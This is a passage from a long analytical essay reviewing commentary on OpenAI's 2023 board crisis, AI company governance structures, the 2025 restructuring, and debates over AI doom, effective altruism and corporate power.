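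Gary Marcus attacked the reply the same day in his newsletter post *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*. He objected mainly that it answered a charge about safety when the old board had complained about candour. He also drew a blunter conclusion than either pair, writing that if OpenAI could not assemble a board that would keep its promises, it should dissolve the nonprofit, as the campaign group Public Citizen had urged.

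### From one failed board to all the others

Toner and McCauley's best-case argument works only if OpenAI's structure was well designed for its purpose, which *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* gives reason to doubt. The title comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who explained why public companies tend to abandon their social commitments. A bidder can offer shareholders a high price for a clean company, intending to make it dirty and more profitable. Each shareholder has too few votes to feel responsible for the outcome, so even those who would prefer a clean company sell. Directors expect this and choose the dirty strategy first to keep control. The usual remedy is to take power away from shareholders.

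OpenAI and Anthropic both did so, but according to the chapter they solved for "the wrong variable". The danger comes from "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who hold large stakes in future profits and whom the company cannot replace, rather than from dispersed shareholders, which private AI companies don't have. An ordinary employee is cautious because she may lose her job if a risky strategy fails, but an AI researcher with shares gains enormously if the risk pays off and can easily find other work if it doesn't. OpenAI had weakened its investors, then gave the same incentives to employees and suppliers, who have far more leverage.

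If that diagnosis is right, the events of November 2023 discredit only OpenAI's design, and a better one might work. The chapter discusses some alternatives. A company could grant staff more shares if it avoids accidents and fewer if it doesn't, but somebody would have to measure safety, and a researcher whose shares vest in three years will not worry about a danger decades away. It could also borrow money on terms that penalise it for dropping its mission, and pay staff in cash instead of shares, but there may not be enough lenders willing to accept a lower return.

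Anthropic is the obvious comparison. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that entitles it, after a set date or amount of investment, to elect three of the company's five directors. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose one another. The chapter is sceptical of this arrangement because the only outsiders who can sue the trustees are large, long-standing shareholders, who might sue a trustee who cost them money but presumably not one who approved an unsafe, profitable product. Anthropic also pays its employees in shares and takes investment from Google and Amazon. The chapter's conclusion is close to Klein's. It advises citizens who think AI is a serious threat not to leave it to private arrangements. However, its account of OpenAI's crisis is openly speculative, and its doubts about Anthropic are predictions.

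In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the law scholars Fried and Reiter agree that directors who guard a company's mission may do too little, but argue that they may also do too much, because they answer to nobody. They cite Unilever's purchase of Ben & Jerry's in 2000, when it accepted independent directors with the power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that the company would not renew the licence of its Israeli licensee. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever overrode them and gave the licensee the rights it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the firing nearly wiped out the investors, and the researchers with the strongest reputation for caution later left to found competitors. By their count, only three companies have ever had such directors, so the pattern rests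 on two cases.

They prefer Anthropic's arrangement because it contains a "kill switch" that lets a large enough majority of shareholders abolish the trust and remove the directors it appointed. They expect this to make the trustees behave sensibly. But it also supports Klein's point, since investors can then remove the people who are supposed to be able to shut the company down.

### Whether the directors simply bungled it

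Many people in November 2023 blamed the directors more than the structure. Commentary from the business school IMD reported that people online were calling the board "embarrassingly inept", and itself criticised the "desperate amateurishness" of the firing, the rehiring and the two interim chief executives in between. On this view, Klein generalised from a badly handled firing, and a better-prepared board would have lined up a successor, written down its evidence and won over the senior managers first.

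The objection has force, but a board that can act only when the staff and the main supplier agree depends on the consent of those it is meant to restrain. It could probably get that consent in a case of plain misconduct, because employees also dislike a chief executive who lies to them. It would struggle when the board thinks a product is dangerous and everyone else thinks it is exciting and lucrative, which is the case the structure was built for. If the board had handled the firing well, it might have removed Altman, but that would not show that it could have stopped a profitable model.

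Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, instead asked how to make it harder for AI labs to overrule their own teams for the public good. He thought these teams would be largely ineffective unless they were independent, and he took independent government agencies as his model. But such agencies rest on laws that somebody else enforces, so a company that copies them still needs an outsider to hold it to its own rules.

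### What the nonprofit kept in 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI gained something like that outsider. It needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object to its turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Fortune (2025) reports that the central promise in the agreements was that decisions about safety and security must come before financial considerations. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, would sit on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, though he would have the right to attend all the company's board meetings.

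On paper, the restructuring left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with strong control over the company. Fried and Reiter explain that it appoints every director of the company and can veto major transactions, and that its safety committee can block the company's actions on safety and security. On those matters, the company's directors must ignore the investors entirely.

Klein's argument, though, was about the board's power in practice, and the 2023 board also had full legal authority. The staff can still leave, and investors now hold ordinary shares with no cap on returns, so the investors have more to lose if the directors restrain the company. The Foundation is also rich, as Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) reports, citing the *New York Times*. Most of its wealth is its stake in the company, so blocking a profitable product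 may shrink its own endowment.

The Foundation and the company also have largely the same directors. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), written by critics of OpenAI, found that only two of the Foundation's 11 directors did not also sit on the company's board. Taylor chairs both boards. Summers had already resigned in November 2025 over his ties to Jeffrey Epstein (Metz, 2025, *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties*). The critics judged that OpenAI had met the minimum terms of the California agreement but not their intent.

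The second of the two separate directors is Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. He joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the agreement's deadline for such an appointment, and the *Report Card* suggests the appointment was a public relations move. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked the world to judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

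The main change since 2023 is that the attorneys general now have specific written promises to enforce. Back then, they could already have sued to enforce the charity's purposes. The new structure combines self-governance with state enforcement, but nobody yet knows whether it could restrain a chief executive whom the staff want to keep.

### The argument in 2026

By 2026 columnists could also cite the court case between Elon Musk and Altman in support of Klein's conclusion. Musk had sued in 2024, accusing OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission. An opinion piece in the *Financial Times*, as the website AI Directory summarises it, took the case as a sign that the most powerful labs cannot police themselves. The writer argued that when huge businesses and personal rivalries collide, it is hard to trust the leaders to set safety rules and follow them. This inference is looser than Klein's,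 because the feud is better evidence of the two men's characters than of whether a well-built institution could restrain them.

One columnist wanted independent institutions that can step in against serious dangers without giving governments full control of advanced AI, and offered Britain's AI Security Institute as an example. The institute tests powerful models, but it is not a regulator and cannot order a company to hold one back. *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End*, a column in BasisPoint Insight, would instead use company law to make public benefit corporations write measurable goals into their governing documents and tie bonuses to those goals.

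The same column in the *Financial Times* cited Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Mythos can also be cited for the other side. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch* (2026), Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 while declaring it too dangerous for general release. Anyone who claims that companies never restrain themselves has to explain that decision, which came at some cost to Anthropic. Klein's claim was narrower. Anthropic's managers chose to hold Mythos back, whereas OpenAI's directors tried to overrule a manager who disagreed with them, which is the situation where a check matters most.

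Some insiders no longer look to OpenAI to restrain itself. David Robinson, who led transparency work on its safety team, resigned and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI labs should run like nuclear plants, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. Nuclear plant operators in the United States need a federal licence. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, allegedly for sharing confidential information, wrote to its directors asking for independent safety checks, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın işten çıkardığı araştırmacılardan yapay zekada güvenlik denetimi çağrısı*. OpenAI said it fully agreed with their recommendations. Toner's demands have become more concrete. She told the Swiss broadcaster SRF that hardly anyone controls these companies, and called for mandatory disclosure and independent auditors.

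Later reporting supports her old warning about industry influence. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives were calling for federal safety rules while the political group Leading the Future was spending millions on at least 48 congressional races. The group opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Greg Brockman and his wife had given it $25 million, which OpenAI said was a personal donation.

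Inc. Russia, citing The Information, reported that in October 2026 the US government still relied on voluntary checks of new models before release. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were setting up their own standards body, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected that rules of this kind would mostly protect the market leaders. Yet the same report contains the best evidence so far against Klein's fear that governments cannot shut AI systems down either. In June the government imposed export restrictions on Anthropic because of possible vulnerabilities in its model Fable, and the company closed access to it. The example is limited, though, because the government acted through trade controls and the closure was temporary.

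## The view that fear of AI doom caused the crisis and was discredited by it

Klein, Toner and McCauley treated OpenAI's board as a safeguard that had failed, but other writers thought the board itself had been the danger. In their account, a few people who believed AI might exterminate humanity had gained control of a thriving company, almost wrecked it over a fantasy, and deserved to lose. Investors took this view early. Lichtenberg (2023) reported in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* that the venture capitalist spent the weekend after the firing raging at the "doomer" movement on X.

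Columnists often combined three charges: that the doomers' beliefs were false, that people with such beliefs govern badly, and that the movement behind them held power it had not earned. These charges rest on different evidence, so a reader can accept any one of them and reject the others.

### Ideology as the explanation for the firing

The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI's Sam Altman Firing Fiasco*, an opinion piece from before Altman's return, makes the fullest case that doomers were behind the firing. The board's motive was unclear. It had hinted at misconduct, but an OpenAI executive then said the removal was "not made in response to malfeasance", and the directors had brought in Emmett Shear, who looked like a random choice. The piece attributes the decision to effective altruism and argues that everyone behind the firing believed to some degree that superintelligent AI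 could wipe out humanity.

Some of the evidence for this view is solid. McCauley sat on the British board of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and she and Toner both sat on the board of the Centre for the Governance of AI. Toner had spoken at effective altruism conferences and worked for Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Shortly before the firing, an OpenAI spokesman had told the news site VentureBeat that none of the directors were effective altruists. Even Garrison Lovely, who defended the movement in *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*, agreed that the spokesman's claim was untrue.

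The argument is much weaker on everyone else. Its author claims that all the directors had links to effective altruism but never mentions D'Angelo, whose vote was needed for a majority. Shear had said he would cut the pace of AI development from a "10 to a two", but the directors hired him after they fired Altman, so his opinions are poor evidence of their motives. The Daily Beast piece includes Shear's fears but leaves out his denial that a disagreement over safety was the reason for the firing.

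Writers disagreed about how many effective altruists were on the board. Andrew Orlowski called the whole board "EA enthusiasts" in *Sam Altman and the cult of effective altruism*, a column for the online magazine *Spiked*. Stuttaford counted three in *National Review*, and the news site Semafor also named three, including D'Angelo. Lovely looked at Semafor's evidence on D'Angelo and found that he had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook, sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company, and had reportedly voiced similar worries about AI. On the movement's online forum, Toner's name appeared 87 times, McCauley's 24 times and D'Angelo's not at all. A forum search is a crude measure, but a count of two is better supported than three or four.

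Stuttaford had better evidence of motive because he used the board's own statement. In its last paragraph, the board said it remained responsible for advancing the mission despite OpenAI's "dramatic growth". He took this as a clear hint that the directors thought growth was threatening what the company stood for. He may be right, but a nonprofit board that had just fired a popular chief executive might restate its mission whatever its reasons for firing him.

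The most colourful evidence came from an article in *The Atlantic*, which described Sutskever leading staff in a chant of "Feel the AGI!" and burning a wooden effigy of an "unaligned" AI, one that does not pursue people's goals. The Daily Beast piece and Stuttaford's column both used the effigy. Jeff John Roberts (2023) also used it in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, remarking that he had never seen the chief executive of *Fortune*, his employer, burn one. Stuttaford saw "superstitious dread" in the burning, but admitted that this dread did not seem to have stopped OpenAI from developing ChatGPT. The anecdote shows how strongly Sutskever felt, but does not connect those feelings with the vote on 17 November. Later testimony is a better guide to what the directors were thinking.

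### Whether the beliefs are false

Orlowski put the likelihood that a "dysfunctional product like ChatGPT" threatens human existence at "nil". Few doomers would disagree with him about ChatGPT as it was in 2023. They worry about later, much more capable systems, and he responded to that worry with ridicule, comparing effective altruists to followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory and calling their fears science fiction.

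The Mercatus Center's *The Fifth Wave*, an essay that also begins with Altman's firing, does give reasons for putting the chance of extinction at "approximately 0, rounded to the nearest millionth of a percent". It argues that doomsday scenarios need people to be too passive or stupid to notice a disaster approaching at any stage. Companies would shut down an AI that hinted at building deadly weapons, if only because the controversy would ruin them, and people could always turn a rogue machine off. It also argues that humanity is hard to kill because eight billion people are spread over six continents. The author expected dangerous people to use AI for dangerous things, and feared that the countermeasures would make ordinary life resemble an American airport.

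The essay gives too little support for such a small number. People often notice danger and respond, but they have to agree that it is real and be able to act in time. The essay assumes companies will switch off a dangerous product, which Klein doubted they could be relied on to do.

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University and a Bloomberg columnist, was more careful. In *Sam Altman's exit*, a November 2023 column that the *Deccan Herald* reprinted, he wrote that zero is "obviously not the right answer" to the question of how likely AI is to destroy humanity. He conceded that if you weigh the risk against the economic gains, "you still end up pretty scared". But he objected to the way doomers frame the question. He argued that humanity already faces nuclear war, asteroids and supervolcanoes, and that AI could reduce such risks by improving science. Since nobody was going to stop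 AI, he said, people should ask how to make it safer. He also complained that the doomers, unlike climate scientists, had no large body of peer-reviewed research behind them.

Cowen's point about the lack of research is fair, and it was a good reason to doubt anyone who claimed to know the odds of doom, but it also applies to his own side. He admitted that there is no scientific way to measure whether AI raises or lowers total risk, and wrote that he would "opt for" more intelligence and science. That is a reasonable bet, but he had no more peer-reviewed evidence for it than his opponents had for theirs.

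Only Stuttaford used the crisis itself as evidence about the beliefs. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff had threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, which did not strike him as how people behave if they think AI might end the world. He accepted that some people at OpenAI were truly worried, and meant this as a caution against overstating the fear there. The threat is suggestive evidence about what the staff believed. A researcher who fears AI might still want to help build it, in the hope of making it safer, and many who joined the threat may never have been afraid. The threat is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous, since that does not depend on how worried its makers are.

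*The Fifth Wave* also gives the best reason not to treat Altman's victory as a defeat for the belief. It joked that the struggle was between people who find AI "a terrifying threat to humanity", meaning Altman and his allies, and a board that found it "super terrifying". Altman himself had publicly warned of catastrophe. If his side held a milder version of the board's belief, its victory could not have refuted that belief.

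In *The end of business class AI doomerism*, a newsletter post on the firing, Read predicted that doomerism would fade for a more ordinary reason. He thought it was much harder to fear an apocalyptic AI after having "monkeyed around in ChatGPT", and that people would lose interest in dramatic harms once AI products did familiar, mundane ones. He was describing how the public's mood might change, and the limits of a 2023 chatbot are little evidence of what its successors can do. In September 2026, The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* described an "outbreak in AI doomer vibes".

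### FTX and the charge of bad governance

A year before OpenAI's crisis, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was effective altruism's most famous donor, and by November 2023 he was awaiting sentence for fraud. OpenAI also had ties to the movement, and on 20 November Roberts, who edited *Fortune*'s cryptocurrency newsletter, compared the two companies' crises.

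His column was more cautious than its headline. He called the matching names "a funny coincidence" and said the two men were wildly different. At FTX, he wrote, talk of effective altruism had been "flimflam to justify robbing people". He called OpenAI "more complicated" and said it was hard to know how much the movement had contributed to the trouble there. The only prediction he called a safe bet was that effective altruism would become even less popular, and in the short run he seems to have been right. Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, begins by admitting that what people were saying about the movement on social media was "pretty grim".

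Semafor made the broader charge that effective altruists were better on message boards than in boardrooms. The firing partly supports this, since the directors did not prepare the staff or Microsoft for it and would not explain their decision. Lovely agreed that they had botched the firing, but pointed out that two of the four directors who voted for it, Sutskever and D'Angelo, held senior posts at multibillion-dollar companies they had co-founded and had only shallow ties to the movement. Blaming effective altruism therefore means assuming that the two inexperienced directors influenced the two experienced ones. Lovely also noted that Semafor had brought up Bankman-Fried without telling readers that Bankman-Fried had been its biggest outside investor, supplying $10 million of the $25 million it raised before its launch.

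Lovely thought FTX was almost the opposite of OpenAI, because essentially nobody could restrain Bankman-Fried, while Altman answered, at least in theory, to a board. In April 2018 effective altruists who were early employees of Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, tried to force him out for dishonesty and reckless risk-taking. They had no power to do it, so they resigned together and warned the Centre for Effective Altruism, where he was a trustee. He stayed on its board until 2019. This history reflects badly on the Centre, but it also shows that people from the movement judged a chief executive correctly and failed to remove him because they lacked the authority that OpenAI's directors had.

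People drew contradictory lessons from FTX and the OpenAI crisis. According to Alexander's *Against learning from dramatic events*, effective altruists were told after FTX to call out a deceptive star chief executive quickly, even without conclusive proof, to insist on strong boards, and to stay quiet in a scandal until they had a good lawyer. OpenAI's directors did something close to all of this, and afterwards people said never to accuse a star chief executive without conclusive proof. A critic could fairly answer that the directors should have gathered their proof first, then acted fast. Even so, two cases that point in opposite directions cannot show that effective altruists are unusually bad at running things.

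Stuttaford wrote that "apocalypticism ought to have no place in a board room", and he blamed OpenAI's governance structure for allowing it there. This criticism did not depend on FTX or on anyone's competence. The independent directors had no shares, so they had nothing to lose if the company failed, and their duty was to "humanity", a term vague enough to justify almost anything. He wanted AI companies to have ordinary boards that work for shareholders and obey the law.

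Stuttaford and Klein had opposite sympathies, but both thought governments should decide what AI does to humanity. Klein feared that governments would do too little, while Stuttaford wanted regulators to build "guardrails rather than roadblocks" and warned that China and Russia would not slow down because of anyone's philosophy.

### Whether the movement held power it had not earned

This charge is the best documented, because donations and board seats leave records. According to the Daily Beast piece, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, got a seat on OpenAI's board after giving the company $30 million, and Toner later replaced him. Open Philanthropy had also put about $300 million into groups working on existential risk from AI, and nearly $100 million into the Georgetown centre where Toner worked. Orlowski wrote that effective altruists had paid for dozens of political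 advisers in the US Senate, the British government and the Labour Party. He cited an estimate that donors aligned with the movement had $46 billion available and gave away about one percent of it, or roughly $460 million, each year.

Both writers stretched this evidence. The *Daily Beast* moved from Toner's employer to Georgetown's separate dealings with China and hinted that she was relaxed about Chinese power, without showing that she had any part in those dealings. Orlowski claimed that effective altruists had "hijacked" the British government's AI safety summit of November 2023. The *Politico* report he quoted described only influence. It said that sympathetic advisers, together with the prime minister's close contact with the heads of AI companies, had "helped push" existential risk up the agenda.

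The directors' critics still have a serious complaint. A small group with unusual beliefs and a few rich backers had gained a say over a technology that affects everyone, without a public vote. But the public had not voted for Altman, Microsoft or Andreessen either, so if the lack of a mandate disqualified the directors, it also disqualified the people who beat them.

The outcome also makes it hard to believe that the movement was very powerful at OpenAI. Toby Ord, who helped found effective altruism, made this reply when he told Guest and Meaker that the bad news was the board's failure to remove Altman. Orlowski saw the crisis as a cult's first high-profile brush with reality, but Ord thought it showed that a safeguard had never worked. He added that if the board had always been powerless to affect the company's behaviour, "exposing that it was powerless was probably a good thing". On his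 reading, the crisis discredited OpenAI's promises about its structure but did not change the case for fearing AI. He thought it more dangerous that some of the world's biggest companies had now joined what had been a race between a few laboratories.

Orlowski himself had made a similar point earlier that week. In UnHerd (2023), on 21 November, he explained the crisis almost entirely by money. He argued that rising interest rates had ended investors' enthusiasm for cryptocurrency and other fashions, and that venture capitalists "badly need AI to be a hit". He wrote that only one side could have won, and mentioned effective altruism in a single sentence, suggesting that it "may have outlived its usefulness for the capitalist class". If investors' need for a hit decided the outcome, Altman would have returned whether or not the directors' fears were sound, so his return is not evidence against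 those fears.

The charge persisted after the crisis. In September 2026, *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, a partisan newsletter post from The Dossier, accused the movement of having operated for years with considerable power and little resistance. That is hard to reconcile with the most famous column of this kind, which had declared the movement dead more than two years earlier.

### Cowen's obituary for the safety movement

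Cowen wrote in a Bloomberg column, which Financial Advisor reprinted, that "May 2024 will be remembered as the month that the AI safety movement died". He thought the movement had probably peaked in March 2023, when many prominent people signed a petition that asked AI developers to stop for six months but had no effect. The Irish Times published the same column as *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more* on 23 May, nine days after Sutskever and Leike announced that they were leaving OpenAI.

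The column mentions neither man, nor the superalignment team. Cowen explained why in a post on his blog, Marginal Revolution, titled *The death of the AI safety movement*. He had drafted the column before some of the recent controversies at OpenAI, and its argument "does not rely on any particular interpretation of those events". Citing the column as a verdict on the resignations therefore misreads it. His claim in the post was also milder. He wrote that "AI safetyism" as an intellectual movement "has peaked" and that safety work would go on. Even the column ends with the weaker claim that the movement's influence "may have waned".

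Cowen's first piece of evidence was a guidance document from Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and his working group on AI. It called for a lot of federal money for AI research and stressed the need to keep America's lead. Cowen inferred that lawmakers would rather face the risks of American AI than Chinese AI with no American counterweight. The document is good evidence that the movement had not won over the Senate's leaders, but it doesn't show that catastrophic risk is small, and Cowen's own wording assumes that American systems carry risks. Sutskever and Leike resigned the same week. Zvi Mowshowitz reported both events in *AI #64*, his weekly newsletter, and called the departures "a terrible sign". The departures might have supported Cowen's claim that the movement was losing its influence, but they would have fit poorly with his reassurance that safety work was just beginning.

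He also said that the biggest obstacles to AI were hundreds of bills in state legislatures, including one in California that he said would require prior approval for advanced systems. He expected Congress to replace them with something lighter. But so many bills cast doubt on the claim that the movement had died, even if many of them had nothing to do with extinction.

Cowen also pointed to competition among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which had all released better products that spring, and he expected more innovation to follow. He was right that nobody had slowed them down. But people who fear catastrophe consider this kind of race one of its most likely causes, because a company that stops to test its system may lose to one that does not. Faster releases cannot show whether Cowen was right to find the competition encouraging or Ord was right to find it dangerous.

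Cowen put more weight on share prices, which were reaching new highs. He thought we should not expect this "if the end of the world were nigh". Investors, unlike most columnists, lose money when they misjudge a risk, so their calm deserves some weight. It suggests that few big investors thought doom was both likely and close, but it cannot rule out a small chance. *The Irish Times* cites a study in which superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) and other experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by the end of the century at 0.38 percent. Spread evenly, that is about one in 20,000 a year, far too small to show up in share prices. Investors can also miss a danger that is close. American shares hit a record in February 2020, just before the pandemic made them crash.

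Share prices may not reveal even a large risk of extinction. Suppose an investor believes that AI has a 30 percent chance of killing everyone and will otherwise double the value of her shares. If everyone dies, her shares and her cash are equally useless, so she need only consider the case where she survives, and then she would rather have the shares. The same is true if she thinks the risk is 5 percent or 60 percent.

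Matthew Yglesias (2026) replied to Cowen in a newsletter post, *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, that the investment advice he had received from people worried about AI safety was mostly optimistic, such as "buy Nvidia". He explained that they believe AI will transform the economy and might then kill everyone, and that the first belief matters more to an investor. He concluded that the opposite of their view, financially, is "it's all a bubble". He found it a little embarrassing for them that their forecasts looked so much like the optimists', but he blamed the optimists for calling them doomers and then wondering why they did not act as though they were doomed.

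Cowen was still making the argument in August 2026, when he replied in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* to the journalist Tom Chivers, who thought that betting against the market would be pointless. Cowen suggested spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts, contracts that let their owner sell shares at a fixed price. A put with a fixed price far below today's share price is cheap and pays off only in a crash. Cowen reasoned that most bad scenarios would include a period of panic and smaller catastrophes when the owner could cash in before everyone died.

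Puts would make sense for someone who expects a slow slide into disaster, but they would be no use if the disaster came suddenly, or after a long boom in which each year's puts had expired. Yglesias also knew committed worriers who recommended calls instead, which pay off if the market soars. If Cowen is right that hardly any worriers buy puts, he has found that they are inconsistent or bad at finance, but they could be both and still be right about AI.

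After discussing markets, Cowen turned to universities and observed that top scientists were not publishing models in *Science* or *Nature* that showed AI ending the world. He was right about models, but that same week *Science* published an article in which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other leading researchers warned of extreme risks from AI. The article made a policy argument without a model, so it did not supply what Cowen had asked for, but it did show that leading researchers were worried even though they had not published such models.

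Surveys point the same way. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* describes one, by Grace and colleagues, of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at big AI conferences. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power at 10 percent or higher. These are opinions, and experts may be poor at forecasting something that has never happened. A model of the risk would be hard to test for the same reason, so the lack of one shows that the subject is immature but doesn't settle how large the risk is.

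Cowen cited the economist Daron Acemoglu, who had recently published a model in which AI raised world output only modestly. Cowen called the paper "hardly a foreboding of doom" and found it notable that Acemoglu had signed the petition for a pause a year before. The forecast is reassuring only if AI stays fairly weak, since a system that barely adds to output is unlikely to take over. But Cowen thought Acemoglu was underestimating AI, and if he was right, he could not take comfort from the forecast. It also isn't clear that Acemoglu had changed his mind. He co-wrote the gloomy Los Angeles Times essay on the board crisis, which was about jobs, wages and democracy, and anyone with those worries could sign a petition for a pause and also expect little growth.

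Cowen's last piece of evidence concerned Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did much to spread the idea of existential risk. Cowen wrote that Bostrom's new book, published in March, had "moved to a more optimistic position", and that Oxford had lost his Future of Humanity Institute "due to unknown reasons". *Deep Utopia* is about how people might live if AI goes well, which a writer can imagine in detail without thinking it likely. Even if Bostrom had changed his mind, that would be one person's opinion. The institute's unexplained closure is not evidence about AI.

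Most of this evidence, some of it good, concerns the movement's influence, and very little bears on whether the movement was right. On that question, Cowen argued separately that nobody can make a technology safe in advance. Societies dealt with the dangers of the printing press and the computer as they arose, and he thought the best way to make AI safe was to build it, let people use it and keep improving it. That is probably true for most of the harm AI does, and it is how engineers learn. But it assumes that people survive each mistake and can correct it, and the doomers fear a mistake that nobody could correct.

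By 2026 Cowen was emphasizing how little anyone could do about AI more than the movement's weakness. In March he argued in The Free Press that America would lose the AI arms race if its government slowed AI development, because its enemies would not slow theirs. In August he wrote in the same publication that he had answered "Not much" when a friend asked what could stop AI or slow it significantly.

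## The view that the quarrel over doom hides who holds power

Columnists who welcomed Altman's return and columnists who regretted it mostly described the same conflict, between people who wanted AI quickly and people who feared it. Other writers thought this story was a distraction. In their view, two small, self-appointed camps were arguing about whether machines might one day rule people, while a few companies were already using machines on people who had no say. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, an essay the security expert Bruce Schneier published in the *New York Times* in September 2023, before the crisis, had already called the AI debate "a contest about control and power" as well as an argument about technology.

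### Fear as a shield

Kenan Malik, a columnist for the British newspaper *The Observer*, applied this idea to OpenAI on 26 November 2023. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Exploitation* (Malik, 2023), he wrote that dread of extinction "seems to have driven" the attempt to remove Altman. His evidence was thin. He cited a researcher who put the chance of a rogue AI destroying humanity within a decade at 20 percent, but that researcher had left OpenAI for Anthropic and was not one of the four directors who fired Altman.

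Most of Malik's argument does not depend on the directors' motives. He thought people feared AI because they overestimated what it could do. He argued that the real problem was that a few people already hold power over the majority, and technology helps them keep it. He pointed to biased software in criminal justice, healthcare and recruitment. For people with power, he wrote, "it makes sense to project problems as technological rather than social", and to place them in the future.

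This view does not fit the board crisis well. The richest people involved, Microsoft's leaders and OpenAI's investors, won by overriding the directors whom Malik considered fearful, so talk of doom did little to protect their power that week.

Malik (2024) found better evidence a few months later, in *Fear of Democracy as Fear of Technology*. He recalled that OpenAI had hidden the inner workings of the model behind ChatGPT, and that Sutskever had defended this as a way to stop malicious people from using it to do harm. When Musk sued the company, it published old emails in which Sutskever told him it was "totally OK to not share the science" and Musk answered "Yup". Malik concluded that fear had become a cover for avoiding scrutiny. The emails do not show that Sutskever's fear was insincere, since someone who really thought AI dangerous would also want to keep the science private. But Malik's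 main complaint was that the company escapes scrutiny, and it does so whether or not the fear is sincere.

Malik named the tactic the "Egbert manoeuvre" after King Egbert in H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which an enlightened elite ends an atomic war by imposing a world government. Egbert remarks that "the governed will show their consent by silence". The manoeuvre is to claim that some technologies are so dangerous that a select few must control them, free from democratic pressure. OpenAI's old board fits that description well, since its six members were to decide on humanity's behalf when the company had built AGI.

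### Two camps an inch apart

Molly White, best known as a critic of cryptocurrency, made a similar argument in *Effective obfuscation*, an essay in her newsletter, Citation Needed. She wrote that effective altruists and effective accelerationists both assume an enormously powerful AGI will arrive soon. Whether people expect it to kill everyone or cure every disease, she argued, they stop talking about biased algorithms, artists' rights, and the hidden human labour behind automated systems. White called this "incredibly convenient" for those who stand to profit from AI.

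The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow took up her argument on 27 November. In Pluralistic's *The real AI fight*, he compared trying to get a superintelligence by building ever larger next-word predictors to trying to get a locomotive by breeding ever faster horses. He said the two camps held the same position, very far from that of people who worry about present harms, such as an insurer's automated system for denying claims. Doctorow did not object to the technology itself. He gave money to a human rights group that used a language model to find police officers' names and roles in wrongful conviction files.

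Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist who now criticises the movement, saw a larger gap between the two camps, though still a small one. In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres imagines a map of ideologies five feet square. The two camps are about an inch apart, and both are about three feet from AI ethics, the field that studies the harm AI does now. Torres puts the camps close together because both hope that civilisation will spread through space, perhaps in the form of beings who are no longer biological.

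But Torres also described a difference that ought to matter to anyone worried about corporate power. Longtermists, the effective altruists who give priority to the far future, want governments to regulate companies trying to build AGI, while most accelerationists are libertarians who want governments to stay out. The shared dream of colonising galaxies helps trace the two movements' origins, but a campaigner who wants to hold OpenAI accountable would find allies only among the longtermists.

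### Whose goals the machines should serve

De Kai, a computer scientist at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, also rejected the choice between speed and safety but did not share Malik's low opinion of the technology. In a guest essay for the *New York Times*, which The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted as *Should A.I. accelerate?*, he warned that AI was about to gain "unimaginably vast power to manipulate our unconscious". He called "speed versus safety" a red herring because it left out which kind of AI people were speeding up or slowing down. He wanted companies to slow the release of algorithms that feed people one conspiracy theory after another, and to speed up the development of systems that reduce polarisation.

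De Kai also asked what the superalignment team was supposed to align AI with. People disagree about free speech and harmful speech, individual liberty and the collective good, and much else, and even OpenAI's few leaders had just failed to agree on their goals. He thought AI researchers overlooked this because they usually train a system to make a number, called the objective function, as large as possible. This works well for a task such as spotting abnormal chest X-rays, but nobody knows how to write such a function for everything humanity wants.

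The team could have replied that it was working on an earlier problem, how to get a system much smarter than people to follow any human instructions. But solving that problem would make De Kai's question more urgent, because whoever gave the instructions would have an extremely capable and obedient system.

Malik went further and argued that algorithms discriminate because they are aligned with human values, since they learn from a world full of discrimination. He confuses what people do with what they want. A hiring program that copies old prejudices imitates human behaviour, but if its makers wanted fair decisions, an alignment researcher would call it an alignment failure. His better point is that somebody has to decide which values count, and people will dispute the choice.

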